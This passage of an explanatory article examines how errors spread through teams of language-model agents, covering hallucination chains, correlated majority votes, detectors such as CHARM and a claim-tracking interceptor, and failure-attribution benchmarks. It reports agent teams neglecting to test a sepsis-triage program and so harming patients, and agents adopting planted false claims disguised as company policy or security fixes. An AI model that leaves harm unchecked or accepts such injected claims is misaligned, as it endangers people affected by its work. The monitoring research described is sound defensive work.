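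Researchers intervened at step 2, 4 or 6 of a workflow and counted the "polluted rounds", the rounds of work already based on an error by that point. There were 1.0 at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6.

These numbers show that the later an error is caught, the more there is to clean up, which is almost inevitable because agents have had more time to build on it. They don't show that the agents resisted the correction. To test for resistance, the researchers would have to give the same correction at each step, allow the same number of rounds afterwards, and compare how often the final answer was right.

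## Do more agents correct errors or amplify them?

The third agent in the museum example put the first agent's mistake into a finished answer with citations. If it had opened the museum's page itself, it could have corrected the mistake. Each added agent might repeat an error or notice it, and experimental results conflict on which happens more often.

### Chains in which errors shrank

*Hallucination Cascade*, by Jamshidi and three colleagues at Polytechnique Montréal, reports that errors shrink as text passes down a chain of agents. The researchers ran 500 chains on ten topics, such as photosynthesis, blockchain and the Roman Empire. Half the chains had two agents and half had three. The first agent answered a prompt, and each later agent received the prompt and all the earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. The agents ran on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct and produced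 1,250 answers.

A program split each answer into separate claims and gave the answer a hallucination score between 0 and 1, where lower is better:

$$H = w\,H_{rule} + (1-w)\,H_{LLM}$$

$H_{LLM}$ is a language model's estimate of how likely the claims are to be false. $H_{rule}$ is the average, over all the claims $c$ in the answer, of

$$r(c) = \frac{(1-s(c)) + \lambda\,\psi(c)}{1+\lambda}$$

where $s(c)$ is the similarity between the claim's embedding and that of the closest reference fact, $\psi(c)$ is its resemblance to typical hallucinations, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that resemblance. The score is not the share of false claims. In this formula $\psi$ never reaches zero, so even a claim identical to a reference fact normally scores above zero.

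The score probably also understates the error in answers that are almost right. "Keller was born in 1958" has almost the same embedding as "Keller was born in 1931", so the rule would treat the false year as well supported. The language model could detect the difference, but it has less influence on these answers because the weight $w$ rises with the answer's average similarity to the reference facts.

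| | First agent | Last agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, hallucination score | 0.413 | 0.345 |
| Two agents, factual accuracy | 0.795 | 0.790 |
| Three agents, hallucination score | 0.422 | 0.272 |
| Three agents, factual accuracy | 0.789 | 0.769 |

In three-agent chains, the hallucination score fell by about a third, but the answers became slightly less accurate. The topic mattered more than the chain, with average scores ranging from 0.265 for photosynthesis to 0.487 for black holes.

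To see how both measures could fall together, the researchers matched each claim with its closest counterpart in the next answer:

| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% | 35.2% |
| Weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| Hallucination preserved | 24.7% | 17.9% | 21.3% |
| Hallucination amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% | 7.3% |
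| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| Overcorrected | 3.4% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| Transformed | 2.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

An overcorrected claim is a true one that the next agent distorted, left without support or needlessly removed. Deleting a false claim improves the hallucination score much as correcting it does, but leaves the reader with no information on the point. The table has no row for true claims that stayed true, so the percentages can't cover all the claims in the answers. They seem to cover mainly claims that were already faulty, which agents repaired far more often than they made worse.

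### The order of the models

The main test has a serious confound between model and position, because GPT-5.3 seems to have gone first in every chain, DeepSeek second and LLaMA third. GPT-5.3's average hallucination score across all its answers was 0.417564, exactly the average for the first agents in the two kinds of chain. LLaMA's was 0.272413, exactly the score of the third agents. The overall average also matches to six decimal places if GPT-5.3 wrote 500 answers, DeepSeek 500 and LLaMA 250.

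If so, the fall from 0.422 to 0.272 could mean that revision removes errors, or that LLaMA's answers score lower in any position. Comparing two-agent with three-agent chains doesn't show which explanation is right, because DeepSeek finished the shorter chains and LLaMA the longer ones. The paper's ranking of LLaMA as the most reliable model has the same weakness, since LLaMA never answered first.

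A separate test did vary the order:

| Order of the models | Final hallucination score | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, DeepSeek, LLaMA | 0.263 | 0.772 |
| DeepSeek, GPT-5.3, LLaMA | 0.271 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.3, LLaMA, DeepSeek | 0.286 | 0.776 |
| LLaMA, GPT-5.3, DeepSeek | 0.304 | 0.781 |
| LLaMA, DeepSeek, GPT-5.3 | 0.326 | 0.789 |
| DeepSeek, LLaMA, GPT-5.3 | 0.338 | 0.791 |

The most useful comparison is GPT-5.3, which scored 0.422 as the first of three agents in the main test and averaged 0.332 as the last of three here. If GPT-5.3 had held both positions in the main test, the score would have fallen by about 0.09 instead of 0.150. The remaining 0.06 or so would come from ending with LLaMA instead. GPT-5.3's accuracy was about 0.79 in both positions, which suggests that the chain lost accuracy because the model changed, not because of the revising.

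This estimate is rough because the paper doesn't report how many chains ran in each order or how their first agents scored. A chain that began with LLaMA and ended with GPT-5.3 could have become worse along the way, and the final scores alone wouldn't show it.

### Revising without searching

None of these agents searched for anything. They could correct an earlier answer only from their own parameters, which hold a great deal about photosynthesis and nothing about an invented museum. The paper's comparison with other methods suggests what searching would add:

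| Method | Hallucination score | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.417 | 0.792 |
| One model revising its own answer | 0.371 | 0.781 |
| RAG | 0.352 | 0.815 |
| Three-agent chain | 0.272 | 0.769 |

RAG gave the most accurate answers, while the chain gave the least accurate answers but had the best hallucination score. The size of RAG's advantage is uncertain because another table in the paper lists RAG with a score of 0.333 and an accuracy of 0.798. The single agent's score matches GPT-5.3's average, so comparing the single agent with the chain probably also means comparing GPT-5.3 with LLaMA.

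The paper announces further tests with chains of five and seven agents and with planted errors but reports no results for them. The longer chains would have shown whether the score keeps falling, and the planted errors would have allowed a direct comparison with the experiments of Xie and colleagues, in which a planted claim reached nearly every agent.

### What "17.2 times" measures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, appear to find the opposite. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task set and design, and report that "independent" agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2. The factor is 4.4 for teams with a central orchestrator, 7.8 for agents that debate, and 5.1 for a mixture of both designs.

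These factors can't refer to wrong answers. A single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks on average, so even a team that failed every task would only have multiplied the failure rate by 1.87. Kim and colleagues estimated the factors from the tokens in the logs of each run, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. For failed tasks they define a separate factor,

$$A_{task} = \frac{1-P_{team}}{1-P_{single}}$$

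where $P$ is the share of tasks solved. They put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates give 0.630/0.534, or 1.18, for independent agents and 0.537/0.534, or 1.01, for agents with an orchestrator. Independent agents therefore failed about a fifth more often than a single agent, while agents with an orchestrator failed about as often.

The rate of factual errors, a third measure, fell by an average of 22.7% in teams where members checked one another's work or an orchestrator checked it, but rose by 4.6% among independent agents. With an orchestrator, the rate of contradictions fell to 9.1%, from a baseline of 12.3% to 18.7%, and the rate of failures to use a fact established earlier in the run fell to 8.3%, from 15.8% to 25.2%.

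The design of the independent teams explains much of their poor result. Three agents worked on the same task separately, and a program joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so an error by any one agent went straight into the result. Every design also had the same total budget, so each member of a team could do less work than a single agent could. The experiment shows that adding agents doesn't by itself remove errors, but it didn't test separate agents whose answers are compared.

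Kim and colleagues later ran three newer models on a set of web-search questions. With GPT-5.2, independent agents solved 35% of the questions and a single agent solved 45%. Independent agents did better than a single agent with Gemini 3.0 Pro (40% to 36%) and Gemini 3.0 Flash (36% to 34%). The original task set had 100 questions, so these small gaps could easily be chance. Still, the results give no sign that independent agents greatly amplify errors regardless of the model used.

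### Agents that leave the checking to others

An extra agent can correct an error only if it looks for one. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in teams look for errors less often than an agent working alone. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required it to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

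The researchers gave the task either to one agent or to a team of nine, with a project manager dividing the work among eight coders. All the agents in a run used the same Claude model, and the researchers ran most combinations of model and design about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

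Stronger models don't always have larger gaps. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. How a model behaves when working alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the logs and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, whether any discovered harm to patients, and whether any then tried to fix it. In the sepsis task with Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a psychology term for people's tendency to do less when others could act instead.

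Across all five models, the single agent's program caught 24.1 percentage points more sepsis cases than the team's. Adjusting statistically for testing, discovery and attempted fixes reduced this difference by 84%, to 3.9 points. Most of that reduction came from the attempted fixes.

That supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't assign some runs to test and others not to. The model that labelled the logs also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels despite instructions to rely on quotations. In the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

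Several plausible remedies failed. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with the two strongest models in the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was for the project manager to name one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any file, and to write a document that set out the safety goals for everyone.

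The safety lead and the document seem to work differently. Teams with a safety lead tested and repaired more, which accounted for 76% of the improvement. Testing and repair accounted for 6% of the improvement from the document alone, so the document probably made agents more cautious in their own parts of the program. With both, teams came close to the single agent on both tasks, except with Opus 4.6 on the recommender, where an 8-point gap remained.

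These tasks measure how agents choose between competing goals, not how a false claim spreads, and the baseline is what a single Claude agent would choose. But a retrieval team could fail in the same way. The agent that looks up Tomas Lind might notice that the biography credits Lind only with the 2009 wing. If its instructions ask for a birth year, it may report the year and leave the discrepancy for another agent to report.

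### When a majority vote helps

Another way to use extra agents is to have several answer the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose that three agents are each right with probability $p$ and that the question has only two possible answers. If the agents err independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

For $p = 0.8$ this is 0.896, so voting cuts the error rate from 20% to about 10%.

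Now suppose that on a share $c$ of the questions, the three agents always give the same answer because they rely on the same page. On those questions the vote is no better than a single agent, so overall accuracy is

$$c\,p + (1-c)(3p^2 - 2p^3)$$

In this simple model, $c$ is also the correlation between any two agents' errors. With $p = 0.8$ it gives:

| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of the majority |
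|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% |
| 0.4 | 85.8% |
| 0.9 | 81.0% |
| 1 | 80.0% |

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, measured a correlation of 0.96. A majority vote of three was right 59.9% of the time, but would have been right 64.9% of the time if errors were independent. By the formula above, 64.9% corresponds to an individual accuracy of about 60%, so voting improved accuracy by essentially nothing.

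Using different models reduces the problem less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors, $\bar{\phi}$, was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that $k$ correlated votes are worth:

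$$n_{eff} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

At this level of correlation, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most $1/0.391$, or about 2.6, independent votes. The nine-model majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which human annotators disagreed, so some of these shared errors may reflect ambiguous questions.

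Voting can also make a shared error worse. Suppose each agent is right 90% of the time on ordinary questions and 40% of the time on misleading ones, such as a question whose best source names two architects. If a fifth of the questions are misleading, a single agent is right 80% of the time overall. A vote among three raises this to 84.8%, because it gains more on the ordinary questions than it loses on the misleading ones. With 101 agents, accuracy on the misleading questions falls to about 2%, and overall accuracy returns to about 80%.

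*Odds Law* (2026) proves that if agents are more likely to be right than wrong under every shared influence, the majority vote converges on the truth as agents are added, though more slowly when their votes are correlated. If some influence makes most of them wrong, adding agents can't remove the resulting errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model fitted to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks.

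Real models are misled by some of the same questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *OrchestraBench* (2026) cites a similar gap on a set of difficult science questions, where at least one agent was right in 95.5% of cases but the orchestrated system was right in only 87.4%.

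Such gaps overstate how much knowledge voting loses. If 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time, but nobody could tell which. To benefit from the one agent that is right, a system needs evidence for that agent's answer, such as a source that the others didn't read.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ partly in where the errors came from. In *Hallucination Cascade*, models made the errors on their own about well-known topics, and the next model often knew enough to correct them. Xie and colleagues planted errors that their agents had little basis for rejecting. Most errors in a retrieval system concern details that no model has memorized, so in this respect they are probably more like the planted errors.

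The experiments also differ in what evidence the later agents had. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of 29,000 runs with faults planted in the messages between agents. A flat arrangement still completed 53% of its tasks, compared with about 3% for chains and hierarchies, because the evidence could reach the answer by another path. But more connections also give errors more ways to spread, so they help only if an agent can tell errors from evidence.

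Different models can correct one another where their knowledge differs. In *Hallucination Cascade*, a chain of three models lowered the hallucination score more than a single model did by revising its own answer, though part of the difference came from ending the chain with LLaMA. If all the agents search the same collection and read the same false page, using different models won't supply the missing evidence.

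The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. In Kim and colleagues' data, teams with an orchestrator "amplified" errors 4.4 times on the token measure, but their share of failed tasks was nearly unchanged and their rate of factual errors fell. The three-agent chain in *Hallucination Cascade* has a lower hallucination score than RAG but answers less accurately.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison in *From Local Errors to System Failures* by running the same system on the same question with and without a particular error. They tested three Qwen models, six team designs and ten sets of questions. They kept the model and the order of the agents the same in both runs, which avoids the confound in *Hallucination Cascade*. They also separated errors planted in one agent's input from errors that every agent received, because in the second case no agent has a clean copy to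 compare with. From the changes in each agent's input and output, they estimated which agent had deteriorated most, beyond any decline passed on by earlier agents. Giving retrieved evidence to that agent raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens.

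## How can errors be caught and traced?

A program can check claims while the agents are working and stop a false one before another agent uses it. If a false claim gets through, engineers can study the log to find out where it began.

### CHARM: three monitors and one alarm

Mishra's detector, CHARM (Cascading Hallucination Aware Resolution and Mitigation), runs alongside a pipeline of five stages: writing the query, retrieval, reasoning, tool use and the final answer. Three monitors examine the output of each stage:

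- The fact verifier compares the output with the evidence retrieved at the start. It uses an entailment model, a small language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another.
- The consistency tracker compares embeddings across stages to detect unusual shifts in meaning, or drift.
- The confidence monitor checks whether the model is more confident than its earlier stages would suggest. It calculates confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in the stage's last sentence.

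Each monitor produces an anomaly score *a* between 0 and 1, and CHARM raises an alarm if

$$0.4\,a_{fact} + 0.4\,a_{drift} + 0.2\,a_{conf} \geq 0.55$$

No single monitor can raise the alarm, because a score of 1 contributes at most 0.4. Suppose an agent reports that Tomas Lind designed museum M, and the fact verifier gives a score of 1 because the museum's page doesn't support this. Raising the alarm would still take another 0.15, from a drift score of 0.375 or a confidence score of 0.75. The drift score may be low, since swapping one architect's name for another barely changes an embedding. Of Mishra's four routes of error, CHARM covers a guess restated as a fact least well, because it assigns that route to the confidence monitor, which can contribute only 0.2.

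Requiring agreement should reduce false alarms, and it lets several moderate signals trigger an alarm together, as three scores of 0.6 would. But the rule is hard to reconcile with Mishra's tests of the monitors one at a time. Under the formula, no monitor should detect any errors by itself, yet even the two weaker ones, the consistency tracker and the confidence monitor, detected 54.7% and 38.3% of the errors planted in HotpotQA runs. These tests presumably used each monitor's own threshold instead of the formula.

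The confidence monitor has a further problem. Its expected confidence at stage *i* is

$$\mu_i = \frac{2 + p_1 + \cdots + p_{i-1}}{4 + (i-1)}$$

where $p_1$ to $p_{i-1}$ are the confidences at the earlier stages, and it flags stage *i* if $p_i$ exceeds $\mu_i$ by more than 0.15. The expectation therefore starts at 0.5 and rises slowly. If a model's confidence is 0.9 at all five stages, the expectations are 0.50, 0.58, 0.63, 0.67 and 0.70, so the monitor flags every stage although the confidence never rose. By itself it wrongly flagged only 3.9% of clean runs, so the confidences in Mishra's experiments were probably lower than this, or the program differed from the formula.

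### How well CHARM worked

Mishra tested CHARM with GPT-4o on 1,500 runs with planted errors: 500 from HotpotQA, 400 from MuSiQue, 400 from 2WikiMultiHopQA and 200 built for the purpose. CHARM detected 89.4% of the errors, counting only alarms that came no more than one stage after the error. It also flagged 5.3% of clean runs. (The paper gives a total of 500 clean runs, but the four sets it lists add up to 600.) The monitors added an average of 215 milliseconds per stage.

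Even a 5.3% false alarm rate can matter if most runs are clean. If one run in ten contained such an error, 1,000 runs would produce about 89 correct alarms and 48 false ones, so about a third of the alarms would be false. Planted errors are also probably easier to detect than natural ones. CHARM flagged every planted error before the final stage, but only 38 of the 50 natural failures in Mishra's pilot.

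If CHARM raises an alarm in the first two stages, it searches again with a changed query. In later stages, it may have an independent agent check the claim, or return to the last clean stage and continue from there. These repairs fixed 91.3% of the errors it detected. CHARM reduced the share of wrong final answers by 82.1%, compared with 18.5% for SelfCheckGPT, which checks only the final answer.

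Most of CHARM's advantage over SelfCheckGPT comes from detecting more errors. This comparison isn't quite fair, because CHARM also repairs errors and SelfCheckGPT only detects them. But SelfCheckGPT detected just 24.3% of the errors, so repairing those at CHARM's success rate would have fixed only about 22% of all errors.

### When the first evidence is false

The fact verifier is only as reliable as the evidence it uses. If the top search result is a travel site that wrongly credits Lind with the 1974 building, the verifier won't flag a report that names Lind. Mishra's fallback also compares each output with a summary of the top three documents and flags it if it diverges from either reference.

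The fallback should work if the other two documents name Ana Keller. The HotpotQA tests were like this, because Mishra replaced only the top document with a false one. The fallback won't work if all three sites copied the same mistake. It can also lead the verifier to flag a correct answer, because an agent that rightly rejects the travel site and answers "Keller" will differ from the top document.

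In a harder test, Mishra added three plausible but false documents alongside the correct source. Detection fell from 91.2% to 84.1%, and false alarms rose to 7.8%. Mishra found that the false documents affected the consistency tracker most. Mishra ran no test without the fallback, so the results don't show how much it helps.

On multi-hop questions, a verifier that used only the first search's results would flag correct facts that came from later searches. Keller's year of birth, for example, comes from the second search, and the museum's page does not support it. But the fact verifier rarely flagged clean runs, which suggests that it also used later results.

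### Tracking claims between agents

Xie and colleagues, who modelled the spread of errors as an epidemic, also built a program that intercepts every message between agents. It handles each message in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, splits the message into separate claims.
2. An entailment model compares each claim with the claims that the program has already confirmed. The program keeps these in a graph that records where each claim came from and which claims support or contradict it.
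3. The program labels the claim green if it follows from the confirmed claims, red if it contradicts them and yellow if it does neither.
4. If any claim is red, the program returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. After a set number of failed attempts, it removes the red claims and delivers the rest.

In the museum example, "Lind designed the museum" would probably start as yellow because nothing confirmed so far would support or contradict it. The program's three modes differ in how they treat yellow claims. A full check searches a knowledge base and has GPT-4o-mini judge the result.

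| Mode | Treatment of yellow claims | Runs in which the final result avoided the false claim | Tokens per successful run | Seconds per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Delivered with a warning | 89% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | Full check if the sender is influential, such as an orchestrator | 93% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | Full check for every yellow claim | 94% | 57,610 | 218 |

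The Strict mode uses almost three times as many tokens as the Speed mode for an improvement of about five percentage points. The percentages are averages over three frameworks, three kinds of task and three ways of presenting the false claim. One of the three presentations left the claim undisguised, and undisguised claims rarely took hold even without protection. Averaged over only the two disguised versions, the figures are 86%, 90% and 93%.

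Individual results varied more. In LangGraph, the Speed mode prevented adoption in only 58.3% of runs when the claim looked like company policy. When the claim looked like an urgent security fix, all three modes prevented adoption in 76.7% of runs, so extra checking of yellow claims made no difference in that case.

Detecting a false claim helps only if the program acts on the detection. In one test, Xie and colleagues left the screening on but turned off the blocking. The final result avoided the false claim in 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no protection, although the screening used about 35,000 tokens per run.

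The tracking program has the same weakness as CHARM's fact verifier. If a false page leads it to confirm that Lind designed the 1974 building, it will give a red label to a later message that names Keller and send that message back for rewriting. The quality of the entailment model therefore matters. On a set of hand-labelled claims, the small model that Xie and colleagues used gave a green label to 2.3% of the claims that shouldn't have received one, while GPT-4o-mini did so for 20.5%. A larger version of the small model made no such mistakes. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of only 52 claims, so these rates are rough.

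After a failure, the same program can process saved messages to show where a false claim entered and which agents repeated it, but Xie and colleagues measured its performance only in live runs.

### A new search or a second reading?

The easiest check is to have an agent reread its own work. When Mishra had the agent review its final answer, it detected only 12.8% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 14.5% of clean runs. Xie and colleagues had agents review each message before sending it, which kept disguised false claims out of the final result in only about 6% of runs. A likely reason is that the false premise is still in the agent's context, and the answer follows from it.

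CHARM's independent checker runs on a different model from the main agent (GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o), searches a separate copy of Wikipedia, and receives only the user's question and the claim to check. For the museum question, it would receive the question and the answer "1958" but nothing about how the agents reached that answer. It would have to look up the museum itself, and might find that Keller designed the original building.

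The checker needs the question as well as the claim. If asked only whether Lind was born in 1958, it would correctly answer yes and miss the error. A new search doesn't remove an ambiguity in the source. The museum's page still names two architects, so the checker could pick Lind too. Different models also often make the same mistakes, and Kohli's nine models were worth only about two independent votes.

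Mishra reports that the independent checker resolved 95.2% of the errors it handled, while self-correction resolved 15.2%. These rates cover different sets of errors, because CHARM uses the checker only from the third stage on, and only when the fact verifier and the consistency tracker both give high scores. The checker also had an unusually good reference, since HotpotQA's answers come from Wikipedia. A company may have no second collection that covers its private files. The model, the context and the collection all changed at once, so the result doesn't show which change helped most. The independent check also doubles the computation.

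Checking against outside evidence helps less when there are few errors to find. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) tested a team of programming agents that write a specification, a plan and a task list before writing code. Before each stage, a program searches the existing code for relevant files and conventions. After each stage, it checks the result, for example by testing whether the files named in the plan exist. Once the code is written, it runs the project's own tests.

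A separate model, Claude Opus 4.6, rated the results 3.66 out of 5 with these checks and 3.51 without them. Average completion time rose from 24 to 37 minutes with the checks. Human reviewers compared results on six tasks without knowing which version had produced them. They cast 19 votes for the version without checks, 8 for the version with them and 33 for a tie. At least 99.7% of the projects' existing tests passed in every version, so those tests had few errors left to catch. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real programming problems, a simpler version of the system solved 58.2% with the checks and 56.5% without them, a difference of about five problems.

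### Evidence never found and evidence ignored

Final-answer accuracy shows that a run failed but not why. One agent may read a museum's page and choose the wrong architect from it. Another may never find the page and guess. Both score zero, but the first needs to read more carefully, while the second needs better queries or a better index.

*SearchAuditor* (2026) separates failures to find evidence from failures to use it in agents that carry out long searches. The agent had never retrieved the decisive evidence in only 22.8% of failures, while in the other 77.2% the main error was in how it used what it had. The most common problems were handling candidate answers poorly (27.2% of all failures) and neglecting a condition in the question (19.1%). In a quarter of all failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text.

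A word-for-word match doesn't prove that the agent overlooked usable evidence, because a year such as 1931 can appear on a page about something else. Such matches occurred in 12.4% of the failures where the agent never retrieved the decisive evidence. Missing evidence accounted for 29% to 33% of failures among the agents that searched least, compared with 16% to 19% among those that searched most. The heavier searchers failed more often by mishandling candidates and conditions, so more searching would probably bring them diminishing returns.

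The balance also depends on the task. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), agents look for papers that could inspire a new research project. About half of the target papers never appeared in an agent's search results. The first search, which used the request as written, supplied about two thirds of the target papers that an agent saw, and later searches added few.

Some failures fall between problems of retrieval and problems of use. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) initially counts a failure as a problem of use if the agent found any of the key documents. Kimi K2.6 had found all of them in 71.4% of its failures of this kind, but gpt-oss-120b had found only some of them in 43.2% of its own, so the count understates gpt-oss-120b's retrieval problems. Even when the evidence was supplied directly, accuracy reached only about 87%. Some of the remaining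 failures come from the benchmark or its scoring rather than the agent's reasoning.

To find out why an agent ignores evidence, researchers can replay a run and change how much the model has to do. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) uses 43 recorded scientific investigations, each cut off just before the agent committed to a diagnosis. Seven models first receive a single experiment, then an experiment with a working hypothesis to defend or revise, and finally the whole log with less and less help. If a model interprets an experiment correctly when shown it alone but not when given the whole log, it has trouble finding or weighing the evidence, not understanding it.

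Correct answers need a similar test, because the model may have known the answer already. Tang and colleagues recommend comparing the answers the model gives with no documents, with the retrieved documents and with the correct evidence. One method they describe, CounterMem, removes the retrieved evidence or replaces it with contradictory evidence to see whether the answer changes. They credit retrieval with a correct answer only if the model could not give it without the evidence and the evidence changed the model's answer.

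### Measuring the steps of a run

Two simple measures describe the search itself. The progress rate is the share of steps that move the task forward:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\text{successful reasoning steps}}{\text{all reasoning steps}}$$

The effective information rate is the share of the retrieved text that turned out to be useful:

$$\mathrm{EIR} = \frac{\text{useful retrieved tokens}}{\text{all retrieved tokens}}$$

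In the earlier run, the agent found the museum page, then the wrong Ana Keller, then the biography. If each search and the reasoning that follows it count as one step, two of the three steps succeeded, so the progress rate is 67%. If each search returned three 100-token passages, and only the museum page and the biography were useful, then 200 of the 900 tokens were useful, and the effective information rate is 22%.

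Neither measure is reliable alone. An agent that retrieves one useful passage about the museum and then stops has an effective information rate of 100%, even though it never finds the year of birth. The progress rate depends on who judges success. In the run that leads to Lind, every step seems to move the task forward unless the judge knows that Keller designed the original building.

Labelled test questions make judging easier. Tang and colleagues describe AgenticRAGTracer, a benchmark that labels each hop of a question but allows different sequences of actions. Another benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, fixes the collection and the supporting documents, so researchers can change the search engine or the agent separately and see which limits the result.

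### Naming the agent and the step

When a system has several agents, engineers also want to know which one caused a failure and when, which researchers call failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest step whose error leads to the system's failure. Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method finds that step. Agent accuracy requires finding only the right agent, which is easier, especially when one agent acts many times.

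Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Their dataset, Who&When, has 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They tried three ways of having a language model examine a log: reading it all at once, reading it step by step until an error appears, and repeatedly halving it and choosing the half that contains the error. The last method needs only six choices for a 64-step log, but all six must be right, so a model that chooses correctly 90% of the time finds the step in 0.9⁶, or 53%, of cases. Their best results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% in identifying the step with the error, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

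Results have improved since then. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests a newer method on the same data with Claude Opus 5, without telling the model the right answer to the original task. The data has two parts: logs from automatically generated teams and 58 logs from a hand-designed system.

| Method, with Claude Opus 5 | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step | Hand-designed system: agent | Hand-designed system: step |
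|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading step by step | 54.4% | 42.4% | 58.6% | 25.9% |
| Adaptive influence graphs | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

Better models probably account for much of the improvement. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists earlier step accuracies for step-by-step reading of 17.8% on the generated teams and 6.9% on the hand-designed system. The influence graphs add a clear gain on the generated teams, but on the hand-designed system the gain in step accuracy is two more logs out of 58.

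Finding the approximate step where an error occurred is easier than finding the exact one. In one test in *DeFA* (2026), reading the Who&When logs step by step identified the exact step in 27.2% of them, came within one step in 41.3%, and came within three steps in 60.9%. An answer that is two steps off could still be useful to an engineer, but a range of three steps either way covers seven steps, which may be most of a short log.

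Scores also need a baseline because mistakes may cluster at certain positions. If 30% of the labelled mistakes were in the first step, a program that always answered "step 1" would score 30% without reading anything. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports how much better a method scores than a baseline that uses only position.

### Larger benchmarks with planted errors

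Labelling failures by hand is slow, and experts may disagree about the cause. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids both problems by planting errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's builders started from successful runs, inserted one controlled error into each and kept only the runs that then failed. They collected 12,326 failures from 15 agent frameworks, labelled by agent, step and type of error (18 types in all). The labels are backed by causal evidence, because each run had succeeded before the error was inserted.

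Such a benchmark can also reveal its answers. Before testing attribution methods on it, *BLADE* (2026) removes the data that shows where the error was planted and withholds the correct answer to the task. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests on 1,750 multi-agent runs and excludes the single-agent runs, because methods already score close to the maximum on those.

High scores on planted errors may not carry over to natural failures. Qi and colleagues warn that planted errors tend to be more regular and have clearer boundaries. A natural failure may combine missing context, an unreliable tool and small misunderstandings that build up over several messages.

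### Failures with more than one cause

Suppose the first museum agent picks Lind, and the second notices the mistake but reports only the year 1958. Either agent could have prevented the wrong answer. A benchmark that labels the earliest mistake would attribute the failure to the first agent and mark a method wrong for naming the second, even though the second agent's instructions might be easier to fix. *DeFA* notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers.

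The log may also be incomplete. If it contains only the agents' messages, an engineer can see that the first agent reported Lind but not whether it misread a correct page or copied a false one. Qi and colleagues cite evidence from another benchmark, TraceElephant, that missing records make attribution less accurate. Saving the retrieved passages and the source of each claim in a message would let the engineer tell which error occurred.

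Another test is to correct the suspected step and rerun the system from there. Qi and colleagues describe DoVer, which treats each diagnosis as a hypothesis and tests it this way. One successful rerun isn't strong evidence that the correction works, because language models can give different answers to the same input. If the system would succeed on 40% of reruns without correction, a single success after a correction could easily be luck. Nine successes in ten corrected reruns, against four in ten uncorrected ones, would be much better evidence.

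## When are several agents worth their cost?

Every added agent has to read instructions and write messages, and each handoff can introduce an error. To justify the extra work and risk of error, a team of agents has to do better than a single agent with the same model, tools and total number of tokens. Many published comparisons don't keep all three equal.

### What a fair comparison requires

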